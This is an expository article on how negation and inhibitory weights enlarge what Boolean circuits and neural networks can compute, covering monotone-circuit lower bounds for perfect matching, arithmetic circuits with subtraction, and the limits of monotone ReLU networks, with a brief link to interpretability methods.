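# What negation and inhibitory weights add to the circuits that neural networks compute

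## Neurons as logic gates, and what non-negative weights rule out

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and sends a single number onward. A connection is excitatory if its weight is positive, so that activity in the first neuron raises the input of the second, and inhibitory if its weight is negative, so that activity in the first lowers it. Trained networks normally contain both kinds of connection.

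A network whose weights are all zero or positive can compute many functions, but not all. Computer scientists have studied this limitation since the 1980s in logical circuits without NOT gates. It now also matters to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers there often explain a language model through the properties of the text that it represents as present, and how those properties combine and excite one another. If much of the computation depends on inhibition, such an explanation could leave out a good part of it.

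### Neurons, gates and circuits

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the artificial neuron to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who described the nerve cell in terms of propositional logic. In its modern form, a neuron with inputs x1 to xn first computes the sum

z = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b

where the w's are the weights and b, the bias, is a constant that does not depend on the input. The neuron then applies a fixed activation function to z. A very common one is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0. Another outputs 1 when z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A neuron with this all-or-nothing activation is a threshold gate. Chen, Oliveira and Servedio (2018), in *Addition is exponentially harder than counting for shallow monotone circuits*, write the gate without a bias: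 it outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value t. A threshold of t and a bias of −t come to the same thing.

When every input is 0 or 1, such neurons work as logic gates. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND, because the sum inside the brackets is 1 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0 or −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A threshold gate with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1 computes OR. Both gates use only positive weights.

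ReLU neurons with non-negative weights cannot compute OR exactly. ReLU(x1 + x2) is positive exactly when at least one input is on, but with both on it gives 2 where OR should give 1. Adding more ReLU neurons with non-negative weights does not help. The slope of a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a second active input always adds at least as much to the output as it would have added alone, but OR requires it to add nothing. With a single inhibitory weight, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals OR on all four inputs.

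A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of the signals it receives, and one gate delivers the output. A circuit's size is usually its number of gates, although Chen and colleagues count wires. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A monotone circuit has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Chen and colleagues note that in circuits of threshold gates, negative weights are equivalent to negation gates. This equivalence connects the sign of a neuron's weights to the older theory of circuits.

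### Why the output can never fall

The negative bias in the formula for AND sets a threshold rather than negating a signal. It raises the excitation that the neuron needs by the same amount on every input. Jurafsky and Martin draw the bias as a weight from an extra unit, which makes a negative bias look like an inhibitory connection, but that unit always has the value 1. To negate a signal, a neuron has to become more active when the signal goes off. The formula 1 − x, the complement of x, does this through its weight of −1 on x, and its bias is positive.

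A function is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers its output. Formally, f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, where x ≤ y means that no coordinate of x is larger than the same coordinate of y. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives house prices as an example, since a larger house typically costs more. The paper defines a monotone network as one with monotone activations, non-negative weights, and biases that can take any value. A modeller might choose such a network because its predictions are guaranteed to preserve the ordering of the inputs.

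The guarantee has a short proof, which Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, set out for networks of any depth. Take two inputs with x ≤ y and look at one neuron in the first layer. The difference between its sum on y and its sum on x is

w1(y1 − x1) + w2(y2 − x2) + … + wn(yn − xn)

The bias cancels, and every weight and every bracket is non-negative, so the difference cannot be negative. Because the activation function is non-decreasing, the neuron's output on y is at least its output on x. This holds for every neuron in the first layer. Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so the same argument applies layer by layer up to the output of the network.

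This holds for any number of neurons or layers and any biases, so making the network larger does not help. Wang and colleagues extend the result to convolutional networks, max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values) and skip connections (which carry a signal past one or more layers).

The theorem requires non-decreasing activation functions as well as non-negative weights. A neuron with the absolute value as its activation could compute |x1 + x2 − 1|, where both inputs have positive weights. This equals 1 on (0,0), 0 when exactly one input is on, and 1 again on (1,1), so the output falls and then rises as the inputs switch on. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the threshold function all meet the condition.

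### Two functions that need an inhibitory weight

The table gives the outputs of four functions of two bits.

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A and not B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between the last two rows, A stays on and B switches from off to on. The output of AND rises from 0 to 1, and the output of OR stays at 1. The outputs of "A and not B" and XOR ("exactly one of the two") fall from 1 to 0, a drop that no monotone network can produce.

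A monotone network cannot closely approximate XOR either. Wang and colleagues suppose that a monotone network matches XOR to within some error ε. Its output must then exceed 1 − ε on (1,0) and stay below ε on (1,1). Monotonicity requires the second output to be at least as large as the first, which is impossible for any ε under one half. A network that outputs one half on every input already achieves an error of one half, so no monotone network of any size has a lower worst-case error on XOR than this constant.

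With one inhibitory weight both functions become easy. "A and not B" takes a single neuron, ReLU(A − B), which is 1 when A is on and B is off, and 0 otherwise. For XOR, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a well-known network with two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(A + B)

h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = ReLU(h1 − 2h2)

With one input on, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The first hidden neuron counts the active inputs, and the second, which is the AND gate from before, cancels that count when both are on. Of the network's six weights, only the −2 is negative. Wang and colleagues also show that one negative weight can be enough. They start from a network with three hidden neurons and non-negative weights that cannot solve XOR, and the network can solve it after they reverse the sign of one output weight.

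XOR is also famous for a reason unrelated to monotonicity. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that no single threshold neuron can compute it, whatever the signs of its weights, because no straight line separates the two inputs on which XOR is 1 from the two on which it is 0. Adding a hidden layer solves this problem. "A and not B" shows that the sign restriction is a separate obstacle, because a single neuron with a negative weight on B can compute it, but no network with only non-negative weights can, however many layers it has.

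### From gates to the features of a language model

The signals in a Boolean circuit are bits with known meanings, but nobody has labelled the signals in a trained network, so interpretability researchers first have to find them. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that a model represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, proposed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations, that is, to weighted combinations of its neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses an idealised version in which each feature is either 1 or 0 on a given input, which makes features directly comparable to the signals in a circuit.

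A conjunctive feature is active only when several earlier features are active together. A car detector in InceptionV1 is roughly conjunctive, responding to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues found that earlier detectors of similar orientation excite the same network's curve detectors, while those of opposing orientation inhibit them. They also found that units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, and saw "some XOR like properties" in this arrangement.

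Features rarely correspond one to one with neurons. In superposition, a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the resulting problem as interference, in which a readout of one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is active. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once. InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which does little harm because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

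Researchers use several tools to separate such features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active on any input. These units serve as estimates of the features. A transcoder has a similar design, but it takes the input to one of a language model's MLP layers, which are built from neurons of the kind described above, and learns to predict that layer's output. It can therefore stand in for the layer's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes the layer's activations.

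Transcoders make it possible to draw an attribution graph, a map of how a model reached its output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, develops a version whose nodes include active features, the prompt's words or word fragments, and candidate outputs. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, and a feature's effect is its activation times a weight. Feature activations in this version are never negative, so an edge from a feature has the sign of its weight, and the graph shows inhibition between features that are both active. Inactive features have no nodes, so the graph omits suppressed features, which would have been active on the prompt if other features had not inhibited them.

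### Three questions about inhibition

Threshold gates need inhibition to compute a Boolean function exactly when the function is not monotone. The proof above shows that they cannot compute non-monotone functions without it. Conversely, AND and OR gates suffice for every monotone function. Each minimal set of inputs that turns the function on gets an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the results. The majority of three bits, for instance, is (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C). ReLU networks with non-negative weights are more restricted, as OR has already shown. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that they compute only convex functions, so no such network of any size can compute the square root, even though it never decreases.

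Every monotone function can be computed without inhibition, but the circuit may be large. The recipe just given needs 352,716 AND gates for the majority of 21 bits. One threshold gate with positive weights also computes it, so negation isn't needed to make this circuit small. For some other monotone functions, negation saves a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

One negative weight was enough for XOR. Any Boolean function can be computed with inhibitory weights only in the first layer, directly on the inputs. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a single ReLU neuron can pick out any one row of a truth table. ReLU(A − B), for example, is 1 only when A = 1 and B = 0. Adding up the neurons for the rows where a function is 1 gives the function. This can take exponentially many neurons, because the truth table for n bits has 2ⁿ rows.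 Whether a network can confine its inhibition to a few places and also stay small is a harder question.

Researchers agree on the theorems but disagree about what follows from them. Some argue that inhibition adds great power, citing the exponential savings it allows. Others argue that a network needs little overhead to do without inhibition, because a positive weight on a signal for "not B" can replace a negative weight on B. Researchers also disagree about how to practice interpretability. Some think the right first description of a language model is positive features that combine by AND, with inhibition added later as a correction. Others think researchers have to trace suppression as well, since a model may give one answer rather than another because inhibition silenced a feature.

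## The case that negation adds exponential power to Boolean circuits

Circuits without NOT gates can compute every monotone function, but for some of these functions they must be enormous, even though small circuits with NOT gates exist. Complexity theorists have proved results of this kind since 1985, many of them about the bipartite perfect matching function.

### Perfect matching with and without subtraction

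Suppose a firm has n workers and n jobs, and each worker can do some of the jobs. Draw a graph with a vertex for each worker and each job, and an edge between each worker and every job they can do. The graph is bipartite, meaning that edges only join workers to jobs. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job that they can do. The function MATCH takes n² bits, one for each possible edge, and outputs 1 if the graph contains a perfect matching. It is monotone, because adding an edge cannot destroy a matching.

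With three workers A, B and C and three jobs 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to hand out the jobs. MATCH is then an OR of six ANDs:

(A1 and B2 and C3) or (A1 and B3 and C2) or (A2 and B1 and C3) or (A2 and B3 and C1) or (A3 and B1 and C2) or (A3 and B2 and C1)

Suppose A can do jobs 1 and 2, while B and C can do only job 3. The graph has the edges A1, A2, B3 and C3. Each of the six ANDs lacks at least one edge, because B and C can't both take job 3. If B learns job 1, the new edge B1 completes the third AND, in which A takes job 2, B takes job 1 and C takes job 3.

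For n workers this formula has n! ANDs, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 workers. A monotone circuit can use far fewer by reusing intermediate results. For every set of k jobs, it computes whether the first k workers can fill exactly those jobs, and it builds each answer from the answers for sets of k − 1 jobs. This takes about n·2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates, which is 10.5 million for 20 workers. The number still roughly doubles with each extra worker.

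Circuits with NOT gates avoid this growth. A method that László Lovász published in 1979 shows how. Write the graph as a square table with a row for each worker and a column for each job. Put a separate variable wherever there is an edge, and 0 everywhere else. The small graph gives this table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ | a₂ | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | b₃ |
| C | 0 | 0 | c₃ |

The determinant of such a table is a sum of products, one for each perfect matching, each with a plus or minus sign. No two products contain exactly the same variables, so they cannot cancel, and the determinant is zero exactly when the graph has no perfect matching. In this example it is zero, but adding the edge B1 makes it −a₂b₁c₃, which corresponds to the matching found above.

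The determinant can also have n! terms, but it can be computed without writing them out. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, and repeating this reduces the table, in about n³ arithmetic steps, to a form from which the determinant is easy to read. In practice the algorithm replaces the variables with random numbers, which gives the right answer with high probability. Boolean gates can do this arithmetic on binary numbers, but only if they include NOT.

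The random numbers are no longer necessary. *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) describes the first deterministic NC algorithm for the problem, found by Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf. Functions in NC have circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most a power of log n, so even shallow circuits of polynomial size can solve the matching problem if they use negation.

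### From Razborov to the 2025 matching theorem

Razborov (1985), in *Lower bounds on monotone complexity of the logical permanent*, proved that every monotone circuit for MATCH has at least n^Ω(log n) gates, where Ω(log n) means at least some fixed multiple of log n once n is large. This bound outgrows every polynomial, so it separates circuits with NOT gates from circuits without them, but it is far from exponential. For n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

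Razborov also proved a lower bound for the clique function, which outputs 1 when a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana soon made that bound exponential, with an exponent of roughly n^(1/3) for graphs with n vertices. Their theorem alone does not show that negation helps, because clique is NP-complete and nobody knows a small circuit for it even with NOT gates.

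Tardos (1987), in *The gap between monotone and non-monotone circuit complexity is exponential*, derived an exponential gap from the clique lower bound in two pages. The proof of that bound tests circuits on only two kinds of graph. Some consist of a single clique of k vertices. In the others, the vertices fall into k − 1 groups with no edges inside a group, so they contain no clique of size k. The same lower bound therefore holds for any monotone function that tells these two kinds apart.

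Tardos looked for such a function among quantities that lie between the size of a graph's largest clique and the smallest number of groups its vertices can be split into with no edge inside a group. Lovász had defined one, now called the theta function, and a polynomial-time algorithm approximates it as closely as desired. Rounding the approximation could destroy monotonicity, so Tardos added a correction that depends on the number of edges. The resulting function is monotone and computable in polynomial time, but any monotone circuit that computes it has exponential size.

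This proved that an exponential gap exists, but for a rather complicated function. For matching itself, Razborov's bound remained the best known for forty years, until Cavalar, Göös and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching*, raised it to 2^(n^(1/3 − o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows.

They also proved the bound for a simpler function called odd factor, which is 1 exactly when every connected piece of the graph has an even number of vertices. An algorithm can compute odd factor using memory proportional to log n.

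A third theorem in the paper concerns AC0, the class of functions with circuits of polynomial size and constant depth whose gates may take any number of inputs. For every constant k, there is a monotone function in AC0 whose monotone circuits need N^Ω((log N)^k) gates, where N is the number of input bits. Michelangelo Grigni and Michael Sipser asked in 1992 whether every monotone function in AC0 has a monotone circuit of polynomial size, and this theorem shows that the answer is no.

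The functions in this theorem are odd factor with many irrelevant bits added to the input. Constant-depth circuits can compute odd factor on n vertices with 2^(n^ε) gates, for any fixed ε above 0. If the irrelevant bits bring the input's length to 2^(n^ε), the circuit has no more gates than input bits. The irrelevant bits do not help a monotone circuit, which still needs 2^(n^(1/3 − o(1))) gates. As a function of the longer input's length, this is more than any polynomial but less than an exponential. Whether some monotone function in AC0 needs monotone circuits of exponential size remains open.

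Two later papers improved the bounds. Rao (2026), in *Monotone circuit lower bounds from spread matchings*, raised the matching bound to exp(Ω(√n)). This bound holds even if a monotone circuit may err on near misses and only has to distinguish graphs with a perfect matching from graphs in which fewer than half of the workers can have jobs at once.

Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Negations are powerful even in small depth*, studied a function from linear algebra. Its input selects columns from a fixed table of bits, and it outputs 1 if those columns have full rank in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. They also restated the earlier bounds in terms of the number of input bits, N, to make them comparable. A bipartite graph on n vertices has on the order of n² possible edges, so an exponent of n^(1/3) becomes N^(1/6), and Rao's √n becomes N^(1/4).

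| Monotone function | With NOT gates | Gates needed without NOT (N input bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's function | polynomial size | 2^(N^(1/6 − o(1))) |
| Perfect matching | polynomial size, depth a power of log N | 2^Ω(N^(1/4)) |
| Full rank | polynomial size, depth about (log N)² | 2^(N^(1/3 − o(1))) |
| Odd factor | polynomial size, from a log-memory algorithm | 2^(N^(1/6 − o(1))) |
| Odd factor with added bits | polynomial size, constant depth | N^Ω((log N)^k) |

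### How the matching proof works

The 2025 proof uses Razborov's approximation method. Cavalar and colleagues suppose that a small monotone circuit computes MATCH. They replace each gate's function, gate by gate, with a much simpler formula that gives the same output on nearly all of a chosen set of test graphs. The formula for the output gate must then compute MATCH correctly on nearly all of those graphs. They also prove that no formula this simple can do so, which means that no small monotone circuit computes MATCH.

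Half of the test graphs consist of one random perfect matching and no other edges, and the circuit must output 1 on all of them. The other half are odd cuts, in which the 2n vertices are coloured black or white at random, with an odd number black, and every worker is joined to every job of the same colour. The number of white vertices is then odd too. A perfect matching would have to pair off the vertices within each colour, which is impossible for an odd number, so the circuit must output 0. The small graph from before is an odd cut, with A, 1 and 2 black and B, C and 3 white.

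These graphs are hard for a monotone circuit because those it must accept have few edges and those it must reject have many. A perfect matching has only n edges, while an odd cut typically has about n²/2, so counting edges would give the wrong answer.

The simple formulas are ORs of ANDs, where each AND checks whether the graph contains all the edges of one partial matching. We can treat such a formula as a list of partial matchings that outputs 1 if the graph contains at least one of them. Let w = log₂ S, where S is the number of gates in the circuit. To keep the formulas simple, we allow each list to contain only matchings with at most w edges, and at most r^ℓ matchings with ℓ edges for each number ℓ. We will choose the number r later.

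An input bit already has this form, since it checks for a single edge. An OR gate's list joins the two incoming lists. An AND gate's list combines every matching on the first list with every matching on the second, except for combinations that would give one worker two jobs. No perfect matching satisfies those combinations, and on an odd cut, where the right answer is 0, dropping them can only change the formula's output from 1 to 0.

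These operations can make the lists too long, and plucking shortens them. Plucking relies on sunflowers, which Rao (2025) defines in *The Story of Sunflowers* as collections of sets in which every pair has the same intersection, called the core. The parts outside the core are the petals. Suppose a list contains 30 matchings, each made up of the edge A1 and one other edge, and these second edges have no vertices in common. In a large odd cut that contains A1, each second edge is present with probability one half, so all 30 are missing with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A single entry that checks only for A1 can therefore replace all 30 matchings with almost no added error.

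The proof needs a looser version, in which petals may overlap. In a matching sunflower with error ε, a random odd cut contains all the edges of at least one petal with probability at least 1 − ε. Whenever a list has more than r^ℓ matchings of size ℓ, Cavalar and colleagues find such a sunflower among them and replace its matchings with its core. The core is easier to satisfy than the matchings it replaces, so plucking never makes the formula reject a perfect matching it previously accepted. The only error it can introduce is wrongly accepting an odd cut.

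They set ε to n^(−3w). Each round of plucking shortens the list, so there are at most n^(2w) rounds at a gate. The probability of a new mistake at that gate is then at most n^(2w) · n^(−3w) = n^(−w).

An AND gate can also produce matchings with up to 2w edges. After plucking, Cavalar and colleagues delete every matching with more than w edges. This can cause mistakes only on the perfect matchings, and such mistakes are rare because a random perfect matching contains a given set of ℓ edges with probability at most (e/n)^ℓ (e ≈ 2.718). The list has at most r^ℓ matchings with ℓ edges, so deleting them all causes a mistake with probability at most (er/n)^ℓ. If r is much smaller than n, the sum of these bounds over all ℓ above w is far below 2^(−w). The circuit has 2^w gates, so the total over all gates tends to 0.

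The list for the output gate should therefore be right on nearly all test graphs. If it contains the empty matching, which every graph satisfies, it accepts every graph, including all the odd cuts. Otherwise each entry has at least one edge, and the probability that a random perfect matching satisfies at least one entry is at most the sum of (er/n)^ℓ over all ℓ ≥ 1. This sum tends to 0 if r is much smaller than n, so the list rejects nearly all the perfect matchings. In both cases the list is wrong on about half of the test graphs.

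It follows that r cannot be much smaller than n. How small r can be depends on how long a list must be before it is certain to contain a matching sunflower. Cavalar and colleagues prove that r can be as small as a constant times w³(log n)². Since w = log S, any monotone circuit for MATCH satisfies

(log S)³ · (log n)² ≥ Ω(n)

Dividing by (log n)² and taking the cube root shows that log S is at least a constant times n^(1/3)/(log n)^(2/3). This gives the theorem, S ≥ 2^(n^(1/3 − o(1))).

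A single NOT gate breaks the argument. The complement of the edge A1 is 1 when A1 is absent. A random perfect matching contains A1 with probability 1/n, so the complement is 1 on nearly all perfect matchings but on only half of the odd cuts. A short list that accepts nearly all perfect matchings must contain the empty matching, and then it also accepts every odd cut, so no short list approximates the complement.

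### What the new sunflower lemma improved

Nearly everything in this proof was available in 1985, including the odd cuts. The new part is the lemma that guarantees matching sunflowers in much shorter lists. It applies to any list of at least (cℓ(log(ℓ/ε))²)^ℓ matchings with ℓ edges each, where c is a constant. In the proof, ℓ is at most 2w and log(1/ε) is 3w log n. Substituting these values gives the w³(log n)² above, where one factor of w comes from ℓ and two come from the squared logarithm.

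Razborov's original argument implies a similar lemma, but it requires lists of about 4^(ℓ²)(cℓ log(1/ε))^(2ℓ) matchings. The ℓ-th root, which gives r, has a factor of 4^ℓ, and this exceeds n once ℓ passes half of log₂ n. Cavalar and colleagues show that the method in general gives a lower bound of about (n/r)^w, for the best choice of w. Razborov's lemma limits w to a small multiple of log n, because r exceeds n beyond that, so the bound is n^Ω(log n). With the new lemma, r grows only as a power of w, so w can reach roughly n^(1/3).

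Matchings required a separate lemma because the edges of an odd cut are not independent. If A1, A2 and B1 are all present, then A, B, 1 and 2 share a colour, so B2 must be present too. The colours of the vertices are independent, except that the number of black vertices must be odd. The proof therefore works with vertices instead of edges. It randomly divides the vertices into ℓ blocks and keeps only the matchings with exactly one edge in each block. For some division, enough matchings remain, and each is determined by its set of 2ℓ vertices.

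By an existing sunflower lemma for ordinary sets, it is very likely that at least one of these vertex sets has only black vertices outside the core. Any edge between two such vertices is in the odd cut. If an edge has one end in the core and that end is white, the proof swaps the colours in its block and applies the lemma again.

The lemma for ordinary sets comes from work by Benjamin Rossman. Alweiss, Lovett, Wu and Zhang greatly improved it in 2019. Cavalar and colleagues note that Rossman's version would also have given an exponential bound for matching, but with a smaller exponent.

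The proof of the bound for MATCH also works for odd factor, because it uses only test graphs on which the two functions agree. In a perfect matching, every connected component has two vertices, while an odd cut always has a component with an odd number of vertices.

### Subtraction in arithmetic circuits

Subtraction is the counterpart of negation in arithmetic circuits, which compute polynomials by adding and multiplying variables and constants. A monotone arithmetic circuit uses no subtraction and only non-negative constants. It can compute any polynomial whose coefficients are all non-negative, so the question is again how many gates it needs.

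Leslie Valiant published "A single negation is exponentially powerful" in 1980. Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues summarise its two results. Some polynomials in n variables with non-negative coefficients have small circuits with subtraction, but need at least 2^Ω(√n) gates without it. A circuit with subtraction never needs more than one subtraction.

The second result has a simple explanation. Write the value at every gate as a difference P − M of two parts that the circuit can compute without subtraction. Sums and products keep this form:

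(P₁ − M₁) + (P₂ − M₂) = (P₁ + P₂) − (M₁ + M₂)

(P₁ − M₁)(P₂ − M₂) = (P₁P₂ + M₁M₂) − (P₁M₂ + M₁P₂)

The circuit can keep the two parts separate and subtract once at the end. This replaces each original gate with at most six. An arithmetic circuit can therefore stay small with only one subtraction, but removing that subtraction can require exponentially more gates.

Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues widened this gap as far as possible. Their n-variable polynomial has a circuit with subtraction that uses only three layers and O(n³) gates, but every monotone circuit for it has at least 2^Ω(n) gates. The exponent in Valiant's lower bound was √n, and the exponent in a 2021 result for three-layer circuits was about n^(1/4).

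The polynomial comes from a graph with n/2 vertices. Each vertex i has two variables, xᵢ₁ for choosing the vertex and xᵢ₀ for leaving it out. Each set of chosen vertices gives one product of n/2 variables, with coefficient (m − 1)², where m is the number of edges with both ends chosen. The coefficient is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when m = 1.

In the smallest case, the graph has two vertices, u and v, and one edge between them. Choosing both vertices gives m = 1, so that product drops out. The other three products have coefficient 1. With subtraction, the polynomial is

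(xᵤ₀ + xᵤ₁)(xᵥ₀ + xᵥ₁) − xᵤ₁xᵥ₁

The first part adds up all four choices at once, and the second removes the unwanted one. This saves nothing at this size, but the same approach works for large graphs because (m − 1)² = (m² + 1) − 2m. The circuit adds up m over all choices by taking each edge in turn, fixing its two ends as chosen, and multiplying the sums xᵢ₀ + xᵢ₁ for all the other vertices. For m², it does the same for each pair of edges. The number of edges in these graphs is proportional to n, so there are on the order of n² pairs, each with a product of at most n/2 factors, which gives a size of O(n³).

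A monotone circuit cannot subtract, so it cannot cancel a term once it has produced it. If a monotone circuit with s gates computes the polynomial, then the polynomial is a sum of roughly s products Q·R, where Q and R have non-negative coefficients and depend on different vertices. Each product combines every choice of vertices in Q with every choice in R. If even one of these combinations has exactly one edge with both ends chosen, the product contains a term that the polynomial lacks. Such combinations are hard to avoid because the graph is an expander, which has many edges across every balanced division of its vertices. Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues use results from communication complexity to show that each allowed product covers only a tiny part of the polynomial, so the sum needs exponentially many products.

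Boolean circuits help to show that such a bound can't be avoided by computing a power of the polynomial without subtraction and then taking a root. Replacing each addition in a monotone arithmetic circuit with OR and each multiplication with AND gives a Boolean circuit that computes whether the polynomial is positive on inputs of 0 and 1. A polynomial and its powers are positive on the same inputs, so a lower bound for this Boolean function applies to all of them.

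Perfect matching is an example of such a function. It corresponds to the permanent, which has the same terms as the determinant but no minus signs. The matching bound therefore implies that every power of the permanent needs exponentially large monotone circuits. But nobody knows a small circuit for the permanent with subtraction either, so this bound does not show how much subtraction helps. *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds* (Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues, 2026) gives another polynomial that has small circuits with subtraction, while every monotone circuit for any of its powers has exponential size.

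### How far the bounds reach

All of these theorems are about specially chosen functions. To prove a gap, researchers need a monotone function that is hard to compute without negation but has a known efficient algorithm that uses it. The examples found so far rely heavily on algebra, where terms can cancel. Matching can be tested with determinants, and full rank by eliminating variables from linear equations.

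Most monotone functions show no such gap. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, a 2026 paper, repeats the standard counting argument that most Boolean functions need circuits of exponential size even with NOT gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. The same argument works for monotone functions. Let a function output 0 when fewer than half of its n inputs are on and 1 when more than half are on, and choose its output freely when exactly half are on. Every such function is monotone, and there are so many that almost all of them need 2ⁿ gates, up to a factor polynomial in n, even with NOT gates. An OR of ANDs can compute any monotone function without negation using 2ⁿ gates, up to a similar factor, so NOT gates can save at most a polynomial factor for a typical monotone function.

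The bounds are also worst-case bounds, which apply to circuits that must be right on every input. The matching proof also implies that a monotone circuit below the size bound does hardly better than guessing on the proof's own test graphs, but these graphs are unusual. A random bipartite graph with 20 workers and 20 jobs, where each edge is present with probability one half, lacks a perfect matching only about 4 times in 100,000. A circuit with no gates that always outputs 1 would be right on nearly all of these random graphs.

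The theorems describe what happens as n grows, and they can fail to give a useful bound at moderate sizes. If the hidden constant in (log S)³(log n)² ≥ Ω(n) were 1, the inequality would require only about 12,000 gates for a million workers and a million jobs, far fewer than the trillion input bits. For a billion of each, it would require more than 10³⁰ gates. Rao's bound has no logarithmic factors to weaken it, but its constant is also unspecified.

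Nobody has proved anything comparable for circuits with NOT gates. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) surveys the best results for specific functions. For many years the highest known lower bound was about 3n gates for n input bits. It rose to 3.1n, and more recently to about 4n for a function computable in polynomial time. An exponential lower bound for an NP problem such as clique would prove that P and NP are different.

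This leaves the effect of negation unknown for many of the most important functions. Without NOT gates, Clique needs exponentially large circuits, but it may need them even with NOT gates, in which case negation would save little. Rao concludes from the contrast between circuits with and without NOT gates that the use of negation in algorithms is a major barrier to proving P ≠ NP.

The bounds also depend on the circuit's inputs. The monotone circuits for matching get a bit that is on when an edge is present, but no bit that is on when the edge is absent. If they received both, the proof would fail at the inputs, because no short list of matchings approximates the complement of an edge.

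## The case that inhibitory weights add power to networks of neurons

A neuron can do more than an AND or OR gate because it adds up its inputs. A single threshold gate can therefore compute the majority function. This adding might make up for the lack of negation, so the lower bounds for AND and OR gates do not automatically apply to neurons. Researchers have since proved exponential gaps for neurons too.

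### Functions that no number of neurons can compute

According to the universal approximation theorem of 1989, a neural network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. Monotone networks cannot do this, as XOR showed. Wang and colleagues describe further limits on a monotone network that sorts points in the plane into two classes by comparing its output with a cut-off. If a point belongs to the class with high outputs, so does every point with larger coordinates. The boundary therefore cannot slope upward or close into a loop, and neither class can consist of separate pieces. For example, the network cannot decide whether x₁ is larger than x₂, because that boundary slopes upward. The point (2,1) passes this test, but raising x₂ to 3 makes it fail.

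The same limit applies to networks with loops, which can carry information from one moment to the next. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors*, studied such networks with threshold neurons and positive weights. An output neuron can respond when input A is followed later by input B, but it cannot limit that response to cases where no C comes in between. C would have to silence the neuron, and extra input never does that in these networks. Apart from this restriction, they can recognise any pattern that a machine with finite memory can, with a delay of at most one time step.

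None of these tasks is monotone. ReLU networks with non-negative weights also fail on some monotone functions, because they can only compute convex functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and applying ReLU to a convex function keeps it convex, because ReLU is itself convex and never decreases. Every neuron therefore computes a convex function of the inputs.

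The square root rises ever more slowly, so it bends the other way. Mikulincer and Reichman give 1/8 as a lower bound on the worst error of any monotone ReLU network that approximates √x between 0 and 1. Three points are enough to derive it. Suppose the network's output N(x) always stays within c of √x. Then N(0) is at most c and N(1) is at most 1 + c. Convexity keeps N(1/4) on or below the line between them:

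N(1/4) ≤ ¾·N(0) + ¼·N(1) ≤ ¼ + c

But √¼ is ½, so N(1/4) must be at least ½ − c. Both conditions can hold only if c is at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 already achieves this error, so extra neurons and layers bring no improvement. One inhibitory weight halves the error. The function

1/16 + 2x − (4/3)·ReLU(x − 1/4)

stays within 1/16 of the square root on the whole interval. It climbs steeply up to x = 1/4, where the subtracted neuron becomes active and slows the rise.

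Monotone ReLU networks cannot approximate some functions arbitrarily well, even when those functions are both monotone and convex. In *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove that every such network approximates max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers, with an average error on the unit square above some fixed positive constant. The proof uses the fact that raising one input of a monotone ReLU network never reduces the slope of the output with respect to any input. The slope of max(x₁, x₂) with respect to x₁ is 1 while x₁ is larger, but it drops to 0 once x₂ rises above x₁.

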